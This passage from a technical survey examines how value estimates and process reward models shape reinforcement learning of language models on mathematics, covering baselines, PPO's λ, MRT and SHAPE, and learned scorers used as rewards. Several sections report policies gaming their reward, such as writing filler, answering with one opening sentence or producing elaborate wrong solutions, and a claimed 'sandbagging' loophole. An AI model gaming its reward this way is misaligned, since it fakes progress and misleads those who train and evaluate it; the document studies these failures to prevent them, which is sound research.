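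In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team measured how much this distinction matters by training 7-billion-parameter step scorers on different kinds of labels. For the cleanest comparison, they labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with eight rollouts per step and hard labels, and once with a 72-billion-parameter model as judge. They also trained scorers on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and on PRM800K, a set of human labels for different solutions.

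One test, ProcessBench, requires each scorer to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score for each problem set is the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without. In the best-of-8 test, each scorer chose one of eight solutions to each problem. The result is the share of chosen solutions with correct final answers, averaged over seven benchmarks.

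| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model (same solutions) | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Rollout labels worked best on school-level problems (GSM8K) and far worse on olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the scorer trained on Qwen's rollouts marked an error in 46% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 5% for the judge-trained scorer. This fits the counting example, since a completer often fails on hard problems even after a sound step. By contrast, the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepted 95% of the correct solutions but located only 4% of the errors.

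The effect of recovered errors also appears in solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. On average, the Math-Shepherd scorer located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, while the scorer trained on human labels located it in 38.2%.

These results count against rollouts as labels of correctness, but they are not evidence that rollouts give poor values. A perfect value model would also do badly on ProcessBench, because it should give a high score to dividing by $x$. In the best-of-8 test, where only the final answer counts, Qwen's rollouts, the judge and the human labels ranked in the reverse order. The differences are at most a point, though, and a simple majority vote over the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the scorers.

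The best-of-8 test also multiplied the step scores together, which suits judgements of correctness but not values. The values after the three lines of the even-numbers exercise are 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Their product is 0.72, although the solution is certainly correct, because the product includes earlier uncertainty that later steps removed. Zhang and colleagues got better answers from scorers trained on rollouts when they used only the last score.

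Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether hard or soft rollout labels train the better step scorer. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no substantial difference. Luo and colleagues found that a scorer trained on soft labels classified steps more accurately than one trained on hard labels (70.1% against 63.3%). Zhang and colleagues found little difference at first, but hard labels did much better once the researchers removed every solution for which the rollouts and the judge gave different locations for the first error. The soft label is the better fit for a value target, because only the soft label averages to the policy's own chance of success.

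That filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and the scorer trained on them roughly matched the judge-trained one. Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter scorer was trained on a larger filtered set and reached 73.5 on ProcessBench. The rollouts added useful information, but the filtered labels depend on a judge's view of each step as well as on outcomes. Liu and colleagues describe other hybrids that have separate outputs for correctness and the chance of success.

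Process reward models still often pass wrong steps in 2026. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen's scorer correctly classified 95.4% of correct steps but only 30.7% of incorrect ones on another benchmark, PRMBench. They attribute this partly to training data that contains far more correct steps than incorrect ones. Human labeling doesn't prevent this imbalance, since 73.1% of the steps in the human-labeled PRM800K are correct. They reduced the share of incorrect steps that passed from 69.3% to 47.1% by training on direct comparisons between a right and a wrong next step.

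They also show why accepting wrong solutions is worse than rejecting correct ones when a scorer selects answers. If half the candidate solutions are correct, and a scorer accepts every correct one and 69% of the wrong ones, the chosen answer will be correct only 59% of the time, however many candidates there are. If a scorer instead accepts no wrong solutions but rejects many correct ones, generating more candidates makes up for the rejections.

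### A value belongs to a policy

The true statement in the counting problem would have a value near 1 for a stronger model that allows for the overlaps. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) notes that a success rate from sampled answers is unbiased for the policy that produced them and specific to that policy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes both the soft and the hard label as functions of the policy that completes the rollouts.

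In Math-Shepherd, the completer was LLemma-7B, and the scorer trained on its rollouts supplied step rewards for two other models, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. The values were therefore not estimated from the rollouts of either model being trained. Even so, Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when a learned scorer rewarded only the whole solution. A step's label can also depend on whether the completer has seen the problem before. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed the questions they were labelling from a completer's training data, its labels matched the human ones markedly less well.

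Training changes the policy, so values go out of date. Wang, Li and colleagues compared their scorer with majority voting for choosing among Mistral-7B's answers on a 500-problem subset of MATH. Before reinforcement learning, the scorer reached 37.3% accuracy and majority voting 35.1%. Afterwards, the scorer reached 41.1% and majority voting 42.3%. They suggest that the original scorer was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model. Pan and colleagues describe a related problem in which a changing policy writes text that is less and less like the scorer's training data, so the scorer has to extrapolate. VinePPO, a version of PPO, avoids outdated values by sampling fresh rollouts from the current policy. PPO continuously updates its value model to keep up with the policy, and *TPPO* (2026) uses rollouts from the policy as a reference for what the value model should predict.

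Using another policy's value as a baseline makes updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction. Using it as a reward can favour the wrong step. Suppose the policy in training succeeds 55% of the time after step A and 50% after step B, while the completer succeeds 40% of the time after A and 60% after B. Rewarding steps by the completer's value favours B, although the policy in training currently does better after A.

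### Measuring progress under a separate prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use such a mismatch deliberately. They call the second policy the prover, written $\mu$, and define a step's progress as the change it makes in the prover's chance of success:

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s).$$

The update then weights each step by

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a),$$

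where the first term comes from the policy's own final outcomes and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second.

If the prover is the policy itself, the extra term only scales the average update by $1 + \alpha$, because $A^\pi$ differs from $Q^\pi$ only by the baseline $V^\pi(s)$. A different prover adds new information. With the numbers for A and B above and $\alpha = 1$, the combined score is 0.15 higher for B than for A. Rewarding B more helps if the policy can learn to finish from B as the prover does, but lowers accuracy if it can't.

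Setlur and colleagues take inspiration from potential-based shaping, but their update lacks that method's guarantee. The progress terms from any step to the end sum to $R - V^\mu(s)$, the final result minus a baseline. If each step received credit for all progress from that point on, no prover would change the direction of the average update. Their update instead credits each step only with its own progress, so the prover can influence learning and can also change which step the update favours.

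A very strong prover is a poor choice because it can solve the problem whether or not the policy has written anything helpful, so almost every step makes zero progress. Rewarding the prover's value itself, $Q^\mu$, is worse. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments with strong provers, policies trained this way only rephrased the question and never solved it. A rephrased question leaves a strong prover's chance of success close to 1, so it earns almost the full reward. Filler like the line in the first section can therefore be rewarded even when the value comes from final outcomes and contains no rule about style.

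A very weak prover fails from almost every state, so its success rate doesn't distinguish between steps either. Setlur and colleagues show that a good prover's chance of success should vary a lot between the steps the policy might take, but shouldn't rank those steps very differently from the policy's own values. One way to get such a prover is to give the policy $K$ attempts and keep the best, which turns a success rate of $p$ into $1-(1-p)^K$. For two steps with success rates of 10% and 20%, the gap is 10 percentage points with one attempt, about 25 with four and about 3 with 32. In their search experiments, $K=4$ worked better than $K=2$ or $K=32$.

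In the reinforcement learning experiments, networks trained to predict progress supplied rewards for Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7 points, and training matched the accuracy of the outcome reward alone with about a sixth of the samples. The best prover for both models was a fixed 2-billion-parameter model, which the trained policies soon surpassed. So the prover doesn't have to solve problems better than the policy being trained, but its ability has to suit the steps it scores.

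### Choices that outcomes leave open

Before seeing any outcomes, a designer makes several choices that affect the value targets, including the prover or completer and its sampling settings. For example, if a rollout that reaches the token limit counts as a failure, approaches that need long reasoning receive lower values, even if the policy would have completed them correctly without the limit.

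Step boundaries determine which prefixes receive a value, though they don't change the value of any given prefix. Wang, Li and colleagues split solutions at line breaks. Luo and colleagues cut them into pieces of roughly equal length without regard to meaning, and argue that many of Math-Shepherd's line-based steps aren't coherent units either. Liu and colleagues list methods that score every token, merge neighbouring steps or cut according to the model's confidence. If the model divides by $x$ and then adds "but x = 0 also works" within the same step, the error gets no separate score.

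Discounting can bring back a preference for short answers. Yu and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, so the value is the probability of a correct answer. With a factor of 0.999 per token, a correct answer 500 tokens away has a value of 0.61, and one 2,000 tokens away has a value of 0.14. If two prefixes are equally likely to succeed, the one with the shorter completion then gets the higher target, much as it would under a hand-written length penalty.

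The answer checker determines which rollouts count as successes. If it accepts only numbers inside certain tags, the value partly measures formatting, and if it accepts lucky guesses, the value includes the chance of guessing correctly. The checker also needs a reference answer. Luo and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero needed none, and that their method is therefore limited to tasks that already have reference answers.

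## Why errors in a value baseline are hard to exploit

A value estimate may be wrong because it rests on too few rollouts, the value network is inaccurate on unfamiliar text, or the policy has changed since the estimate was made. The harm depends on how the update uses the estimate. If training only subtracts it as a baseline, even a large error can't change which steps the update reinforces on average.

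### Why the baseline cancels

Let $b(s)$ be any number that depends on the state $s$ but not on the step $a$ that the policy takes next. It contributes $-b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$ to the policy gradient. The average of this term over all the steps the policy might take is

$$-b(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} = -b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = -b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0 .$$

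The probabilities of all possible steps add up to 1 under any policy, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A baseline that is too high makes every step look worse by the same amount, but training can't make every step less probable.

Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between a good step, after which it succeeds 60% of the time, and a filler step, after which it succeeds 40% of the time. If one parameter sets the log-odds of the good step, then $\nabla\log\pi$ is +0.5 for the good step and −0.5 for the filler. The average update is

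$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.6 - b) \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.4 - b) = 0.05 ,$$

which favours the good step for every $b$. What changes is the noise. With the correct value of 0.5 as the baseline, the variance of the update from a single sample is 0.06. A baseline of 0.9 raises it to 0.10, so training needs about two-thirds more samples for the same precision. That is still better than no baseline at all, which gives 0.12. But a baseline of 10 gives a variance of 22.6, and noise on that scale could easily wreck a training run.

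The baseline cancels only if it does not depend on the current step. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a more general condition, under which a baseline may also use information hidden from the policy if that information is independent of the current token given the text so far. The reference answer and other responses to the same problem meet this condition, but the rest of the current response and its final result do not. A baseline given the final result might equal it, which would make every advantage zero.

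The proof doesn't require the baseline to estimate the value, so a biased value estimate doesn't bias the update when training only subtracts it. In *GRPO-λ*, Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) argue for changing GRPO partly because its group mean is a biased estimate for every token after the first. They are right that it estimates later values poorly, since it measures the chance of success from the problem alone. Their method beat GRPO by about 3 points on average over five benchmarks, but it kept the group advantage and changed how much each token's probability counts in the update.

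The proof also does not require the baseline to come from final outcomes. The best argument for outcome-derived values therefore rests largely on how training uses them. Subtracting a baseline is safe whatever its source, and one derived from outcomes removes a lot of noise.

The proof covers only the plain policy gradient. PPO makes several updates on each batch and clips them differently for positive and negative advantages, so a wrong baseline can slightly affect the later updates. The return also has to measure the right thing, since even a perfect baseline won't help if the checker accepts wrong answers.

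### One wrong value in three uses

Now suppose a value model correctly rates the state before the choice at 0.5 and the state after the good step at 0.6, but rates the state after the filler at 0.9 instead of the correct 0.4. More filler changes neither the 40% chance of success nor the 0.9 rating. The table shows the average credit the first step receives, before training subtracts the baseline of 0.5.

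| What training credits to the step | Good step | One filler step | Ten filler steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final outcome | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The value of the next state (one-step bootstrapping) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The sum of all later values, plus the outcome | 1.2 | 1.3 | 9.4 |

When the return is the final outcome, the good step scores 0.2 higher on average than the filler. The wrong rating of 0.9 is still the baseline for the text the policy writes after the filler, which gives that text an average advantage of −0.5. But the same 0.9 is subtracted from the return of every possible continuation, so it cancels out in the expected policy gradient.

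One-step bootstrapping credits the filler with 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the alternative. When the rating later drops back to 0.4, the step after the filler receives the 0.5 loss. That loss is the same for every option at that step, so it cancels and does not correct the filler's gain.

Repeating the filler doesn't increase the gain from bootstrapping, because the second filler step moves from one state rated 0.9 to another and earns nothing. A policy can therefore gain at most the size of the error. Summing the values removes this limit. Each further filler step adds 0.9, so ten filler steps score 8.2 more than the good step, and a hundred score 89.2 more.

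PPO can also correct the mistake. As the policy writes more filler, the value model is trained on more failures that follow filler, and its rating of filler falls towards 0.4. A scorer frozen during training never makes this correction.

### How λ mixes outcomes and estimates

PPO normally falls between the first two rows of the table. Its advantage estimate is the bootstrapped target $y_t$ from the previous section, a blend of the final result and value estimates, minus the baseline $V_\phi(s_t)$. Errors in the baseline cancel, but errors in the value estimates inside $y_t$ don't, because those estimates describe states after the current token, which the policy can influence by its choice of token. The estimate for the state $k$ tokens ahead has a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, so these estimates drop out only when λ is 1.

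At λ = 0.95, the estimate for the next state has a weight of 5%. If only that state is overrated, by 0.5 as in the example, the filler's credit rises from 0.4 to 0.425, still well below the good step's. But a network that overrates one state will usually overrate the next as well, because neighbouring states share almost all their text. A stretch of $n$ overrated tokens has a combined weight of $1-\lambda^n$, so the filler gets more credit than the good step once $0.5\,(1-\lambda^n)$ exceeds 0.2.

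| λ | Weight of one overrated token | Weight of 100 overrated tokens | Overrated tokens needed for the filler to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 99.4% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 63% | 51 |
| 0.999888 | 0.01% | 1.1% | about 4,600 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

At the usual setting of 0.95, a short overrated phrase is enough to reverse the update. With 100 overrated tokens, the filler's credit is 0.897, almost the same as with one-step bootstrapping.

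### What the training experiments measured

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested the accuracy of PPO's value networks. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B on school-level and competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. For comparison, they estimated the true value of each reasoning step by sampling 256 rollouts from it. The 7-billion-parameter model's value network often rated hopeless states as promising and vice versa. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training.

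A standard check had not revealed this. The value networks explained between 70% and 90% of the variance in returns, which normally indicates a well-trained network. But a network can score well on this check by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it cannot compare two ways of continuing the same solution. The differences between continuations are also small, since most steps in the sampled solutions hardly changed the chance of success.

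The authors' alternative, also called VinePPO, replaces the network with fresh rollouts from the current policy, nine per state by default. The advantage of a step is the average result after it minus the average result before it:

$$\hat A(s_t,a_t) = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that the resulting update is unbiased even with a single rollout per state, although it looks like the one-step bootstrapping that favoured the filler. Rollouts from the state after the filler succeed 40% of the time on average. Eight or more out of nine will succeed by luck about 0.4% of the time, but the policy can't learn to cause this. Bootstrapping becomes exploitable when an error recurs whenever the policy writes the same sort of text.

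VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about a ninth of the updates with the smaller model, and in a bit over a third with the larger one. The extra rollouts made each update slower, but total training time still fell by factors of 3.0 and 1.5. VinePPO also reached higher final accuracy on both datasets. PPO used λ = 1, which had done best in a search from 0.95 upwards, so its value network served only as a baseline. Its slower learning is what the proof would predict from a bad baseline. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the whole difference to better value estimates. But VinePPO also replaces the single final outcome with an average over rollouts, which itself reduces noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong baseline.

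In an experiment at ByteDance, value errors did more than add noise. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with PPO at λ = 0.95. As is common, they started the value model from a reward model, which had learned to score finished responses. It gave low ratings to unfinished text, and the earlier the position, the lower the rating. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

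Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse to inflated advantages for early tokens. Low early value estimates can make the update favour stopping. Suppose a policy would succeed 40% of the time if it kept reasoning and 30% if it answered now, but the value model estimates 0.1 for this state and the next few hundred. Answering now gives an average return of 0.3, because the actual outcome replaces the estimates. Continuing gives about 0.1 at λ = 0.95, because nearly all the weight is on the low estimates, so the update favours answering now even though continuing succeeds more often. At λ = 1, continuing gives 0.4 and the update favours it.

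The proposed fix, VC-PPO, first trains the value model on the final results of responses from a fixed policy. During main training, the value model keeps learning from final results alone, while the policy's advantages are computed with a separate λ. On AIME problems, with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%.

With the value model's λ fixed at 1, the policy scored 34.3% when its separate λ was 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. It did worst at 1 even though that setting is safest against value errors. DeepSeek-AI had found that 1 did better than 0.95. A likely reason for the difference is that a value model with good initial training makes smaller errors, so the noise that bootstrapping removes matters more than the bias it adds.

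Yuan and colleagues also claim that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy update for any λ. Their derivation correctly drops the subtracted term $V(s_t)$, but the value estimates of later states remain in the formula. At λ = 0.95, a value function that rates filler at 0.9 would still push the policy towards filler.

*LE CRITIQUE* (August 2026) is the cleanest test of the baseline alone. Venkatraman and colleagues set λ to 1 for both the policy and the value model in all their main experiments. They gave some value models extra information, such as the reference answer or a completed Sudoku grid. Because the value served only as a baseline, this information could help the policy only by reducing noise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general reasoning puzzles, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and on Sudoku, with two or three runs per setting. Policies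 trained with the better-informed baseline earned the highest training reward in every setting, with the largest gain in Sudoku.

An ordinary value network was a worse baseline than the plain group mean on the program and Sudoku tasks. For Sudoku, Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a poor value network slowed the policy early on and the delay compounded. So noise can slow learning even when it doesn't favour any particular behaviour. They also found that lowering the policy's λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved reward on the reasoning puzzles. At that setting, the first token of an 8,192-token response still gets 40% of its signal from the real outcome, compared with practically none at 0.95. Earlier comparisons between 0.95 and 1 had skipped this range.

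None of these three experiments measured reward hacking. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured accuracy and the quality of the value estimates, Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy and length, and Venkatraman and colleagues measured training reward, which would also rise if a policy learned to exploit the checker. Yuan and colleagues removed the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model because they argued that a rule-based check of the answer can't be hacked the way a reward model can. The experiments do show that bad baselines slow learning and that bootstrapping from bad values can change behaviour, but the claim that a policy can't benefit from errors in a baseline rests on the proof.

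### Does MRT reward detours?

The proof can settle part of a recent dispute about rewards for progress. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang et al., 2025) introduced a method called MRT, which divides a long piece of reasoning into segments, for example at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". After a segment, the model has to stop reasoning and give its best answer. The share of correct answers over several attempts is the potential, Φ. This measures the chance of success if the model answers now, while the value measures the chance if it continues without interruption.

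Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, argue that MRT has a loophole. They write its advantage for segment $k$ as

$$A_k = R + \alpha\,\big(R - \Phi(s_k)\big),$$

where $R$ is the final outcome and α sets the size of the bonus. A correct answer reached from a low potential earns a larger bonus. According to Ai and colleagues, this encourages a model to take deliberate detours into low-potential states and then collect the bonus for recovering. They call this sandbagging.

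Whether the formula does so depends on when the potential is measured. Suppose α is 0.3 and the potential is 0.4 before the segment. A direct segment raises the potential to 0.6 and leads to a correct final answer 60% of the time. A detour lowers it to 0.2 but still leads to a correct final answer 55% of the time.

| Average credit for the segment | Direct | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome bonus minus potential before the segment | 0.66 | 0.595 |
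| Outcome bonus minus potential after the segment | 0.60 | 0.655 |
| Outcome plus α times the change in potential | 0.66 | 0.49 |

If training subtracts the potential after the segment, the detour scores higher and the criticism is right, because the segment lowers the amount deducted from its own reward. If training instead subtracts the potential before the segment, that potential is a baseline the segment can't affect. The formula becomes $(1+\alpha)R$ minus a constant, so it favours the same segments as the outcome reward. A later segment that starts from a low potential gets a larger advantage, but so does every alternative to it.

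In SHAPE's formulas, $\Phi(s_k)$ is the potential before a segment and $\Phi(s_{k+1})$ is the potential after it. Read this way, the version of MRT that Ai and colleagues criticise doesn't reward detours. It would reward them if training also credited each segment with all later bonuses, because a detour lowers the potentials subtracted in those bonuses. Ai and colleagues do speak of cumulative bonuses, but their formula gives each segment only its own. They also say that the intermediate potentials cancel when one adds up the advantages, but in this formula they don't. Over $K$ segments, the bonuses add up to $\alpha\left(KR - \sum_k \Phi(s_k)\right)$.

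They do cancel in MRT's own definition. Qu and colleagues define the progress of a segment $z$ after the text $c$ as

$$r_{\text{prg}}(z; c) = \Phi(c, z) - \Phi(c),$$

the potential after the segment minus the potential before it. This is the last row of the table. A detour that lowers the potential from 0.5 to 0.2 costs 0.3, and a full recovery earns it back. The training objective also takes the text before each segment from an earlier version of the policy, so a segment gets no credit for the recoveries it makes possible. If anything, this definition errs in the other direction and discourages a segment that explores a risky idea, even when the idea would pay off later.

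Qu and colleagues' reinforcement learning procedure is closer to SHAPE's version. A saved copy of the policy writes part of a solution and stops after a random number of segments. The current policy then writes several continuations from that point. Extra attempts from the same point, which must answer immediately, are used to measure the potential there. The natural reading is that each continuation earns its final result plus α times the difference between that result and the shared potential. All the continuations start from the same text, so none of them can change the potential. On this reading, the bonus only rescales the outcome reward and subtracts a baseline, and any gain over GRPO must come from something else, such as practice at finishing partial solutions.

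As evidence of sandbagging, Ai and colleagues tracked how often the potential fell from one segment to the next during training. Under MRT this rate was volatile and had late spikes, while under SHAPE it declined steadily. But SHAPE penalises such drops directly, so a lower rate is expected. A drop can also come from a failed attempt to make progress, or from measurement noise, since each potential is estimated from only eight short answers. Qu and colleagues had already seen accuracy stall or fall from segment to segment in long responses by a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model that had never received a progress bonus. Evidence of sandbagging would have to show that the drops raised the reward and became more common for that reason.

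SHAPE's main results also fit poorly with the charge that MRT rewards detours. A model that had learned to take detours should write longer responses, but MRT's were 14% to 24% shorter than GRPO's. Elsewhere, SHAPE describes MRT's reward as "not hackable".

| Average over five mathematics benchmarks | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
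| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE did best on both measures with all three models. These gains may have come from something other than closing a loophole, because SHAPE also splits the text differently, gives more weight to tokens where the policy was uncertain, and discourages length. Qu and colleagues reported smaller differences in their own tests, where MRT averaged about one point more than GRPO on each of two models.

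### The length bias that SHAPE adds on purpose

SHAPE's advantage for a segment is

$$A_k = R + \alpha\,\big(\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big),$$

with α = 0.3. The factor $\gamma_k$ falls in a straight line from 1 for a very short segment to 0.9 for one that reaches a chosen reference length. The potentials come from final answers, but the preference for short segments comes from the designers, who call it an inductive bias.

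The length penalty is larger in more promising states. A full-length segment that leaves the potential at 0.8 loses 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024, while the same segment at a potential of 0 loses nothing. Ai and colleagues intended this, because it lets the model explore freely while it is stuck and penalizes padding once it is close to an answer.

SHAPE is also easier to exploit than a pure baseline because its reward includes the potential after the segment. Each segment earns only its own change in potential, so the later deductions that make potential-based shaping safe don't affect its reward. If the model writes down a likely answer early, its immediate answers may become more accurate while its chance of eventual success stays the same, and the segment still earns a bonus. The fresh rollouts keep the potential up to date, but they measure how well the model can answer immediately, in at most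 about 16 tokens.

Strengthening the length bias by lowering the minimum $\gamma_k$ from 0.9 to 0.7 shortened responses to the 2024 AIME problems from 6,164 to 4,580 tokens on average. Ai and colleagues report that performance collapsed because the model cut its reasoning short. At 0.7, a long segment that raises the potential from 7/8 to 1 changes the bracket by 0.7 − 0.875 = −0.175, so the bonus penalizes correct progress. But α reduces this penalty to about 0.05, while a correct answer still earns 1, so Ai and colleagues go too far in concluding that the collapse was mathematically inevitable.

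## What happens when a learned value model becomes the reward

When a value estimate is the reward and not just a baseline, training reinforces any text the value model overrates. Training the value model on final outcomes doesn't remove this risk. Gao and colleagues' policy exploited a scorer that had learned from rollouts, but largely because training summed the scores, which rewarded padding. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a policy can exploit a value model when padding adds no reward.

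Agrawal and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate step scorers by their effect on policy training. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two public scorers this way, without an outcome reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on problems from the 2024 AIME.

| | Skywork's scorer (1.5B) | Qwen's scorer (7B) |
|---|---|---|
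| What it estimates | Chance of success after each step | Whether each step is correct, to find the first error |
| Reward for a response | Score of the last step | Lowest step score |
| Reward during training | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 updates |
| Accuracy | Peaked at 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the policy wrote | Elaborate, flawed solutions | One opening sentence |

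Neither reward adds up step scores, so accumulation can't explain these results. Skywork's scorer is a learned value model. With exact estimates, it would score a finished response 1 if correct and 0 if not, so the average reward would equal the accuracy. Instead, the average reward reached more than twenty times the accuracy.

With Qwen's scorer, the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so it scores well for the same reason that "Thank you." did in the PURE experiments. An accurate value model would give this response a value of zero because it ends without an answer. Even if the model scored it as the start of a solution, the value would be only this policy's chance of solving an AIME problem, which is a few percent at most.

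### How much of the gain was style

Tiwari and colleagues then tested whether the policy trained on Skywork's scores had learned better reasoning or only a style that Skywork scores highly. They rephrased its solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which it hadn't trained on, without changing the mathematics. The original policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's 0.641, and the rephrased versions 0.472. Training had added 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%.

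Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average, although that check used the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the scorer. The drop of 0.169 therefore suggests that the trained policy's scores depended unusually heavily on its wording. Rephrasing solutions from the original policy as well would make the comparison stronger.

Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% of the gain a content component, but it is not necessarily better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems hardly moved. An elaborate, wrong derivation is still elaborate after rephrasing, so the share of the gain that came from hacking may be much larger than the 43% that depended on wording.

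The experiment was also a severe test. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy produces very few correct solutions at this level, so training has little to reinforce except the scorer's mistakes. On easier problems, more of the high-scoring solutions would be correct. An outcome reward might also have helped, as it did in PURE even when only a tenth of the problems had reference answers. The result shows that estimating success doesn't by itself make a scorer hard to game, but it doesn't show how often such scorers fail in ordinary training.

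### Why a frozen scorer becomes less accurate

A scorer learns by reducing its average error on a collection of texts. Rare kinds of text barely affect this average, so the scorer can be badly wrong about them. Policy training then makes high-scoring text more common, whether the solution is good or the scorer is mistaken.

Suppose 99% of a policy's responses are ordinary solutions that succeed 10% of the time and that the value model scores at 0.1. The other 1% are written in an odd style, never succeed and score 0.9. The average score is 0.108 and the true success rate is 9.9%, so the value model looks accurate on average. If training raises the odd style's share to 99%, the average score rises to 0.892 and the success rate falls to 0.1%. The value model scores each kind of response the same as before, but most responses are now the kind it overrates.

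Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the usual measure of drift, the KL divergence, the best policy gives a response $y$ with score $r(y)$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the odd style still rises from 1% to 97% of responses. At $\beta = 1$, it reaches only 2%, but the penalty would limit a rare style of good solution just as much.

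Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, measured this loss of accuracy as they trained a policy. A frozen scorer was highly accurate at first in distinguishing the policy's correct responses from its wrong ones, but it gradually got worse, while scorers that they kept updating improved.

### Updating the scorer on fresh outcomes

Their method, PRIME, retrains the scorer on the policy's latest responses. Estimating new step labels with rollouts would take about ten times as many samples, so PRIME uses only final results. It relies on a formula from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), in which the scorer is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$. The reward for a token compares the scorer's probability for that token with a reference model's:

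$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}, \qquad \beta = 0.05 .$$

Here $\beta$ only sets the scale of the reward. A token that the scorer considers twice as likely as the reference model does earns 0.035. The token rewards add up to

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

and training treats this total as the log-odds that the answer is correct. A total of 2.2, for example, means a predicted chance of 90%. The scorer minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and the actual results, so it learns to make correct responses more probable than the reference model does and wrong ones less probable. No one has to label a step.

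In each round of PRIME, the policy writes four responses per problem and a checker marks the answers. PRIME drops problems that were too easy or too hard, calculates the token rewards, and updates the scorer on the same results. The policy then learns from both the token rewards and the outcome reward. The scorer and the reference model both start as copies of the policy, so every token reward is zero at first.

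After 240 updates with PRIME, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% with outcome rewards alone. PRIME also reached the same training reward in 40% as many updates. A scorer already trained on 500,000 extra responses gave worse results than one that started as a copy of the policy, and freezing the pretrained scorer was worse than updating it.

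In one comparison, the scorer helped more as a reward than as a baseline. The benchmark average was 36.0% with outcome rewards and no baseline, 36.6% with the scorer as a baseline, and 37.8% with its token rewards added. However, the baseline was the scorer's running total, which is in log-odds, while the return was 0 or 1. A state with a 90% chance of success therefore had a baseline of 2.2, when 0.9 would have removed more noise.

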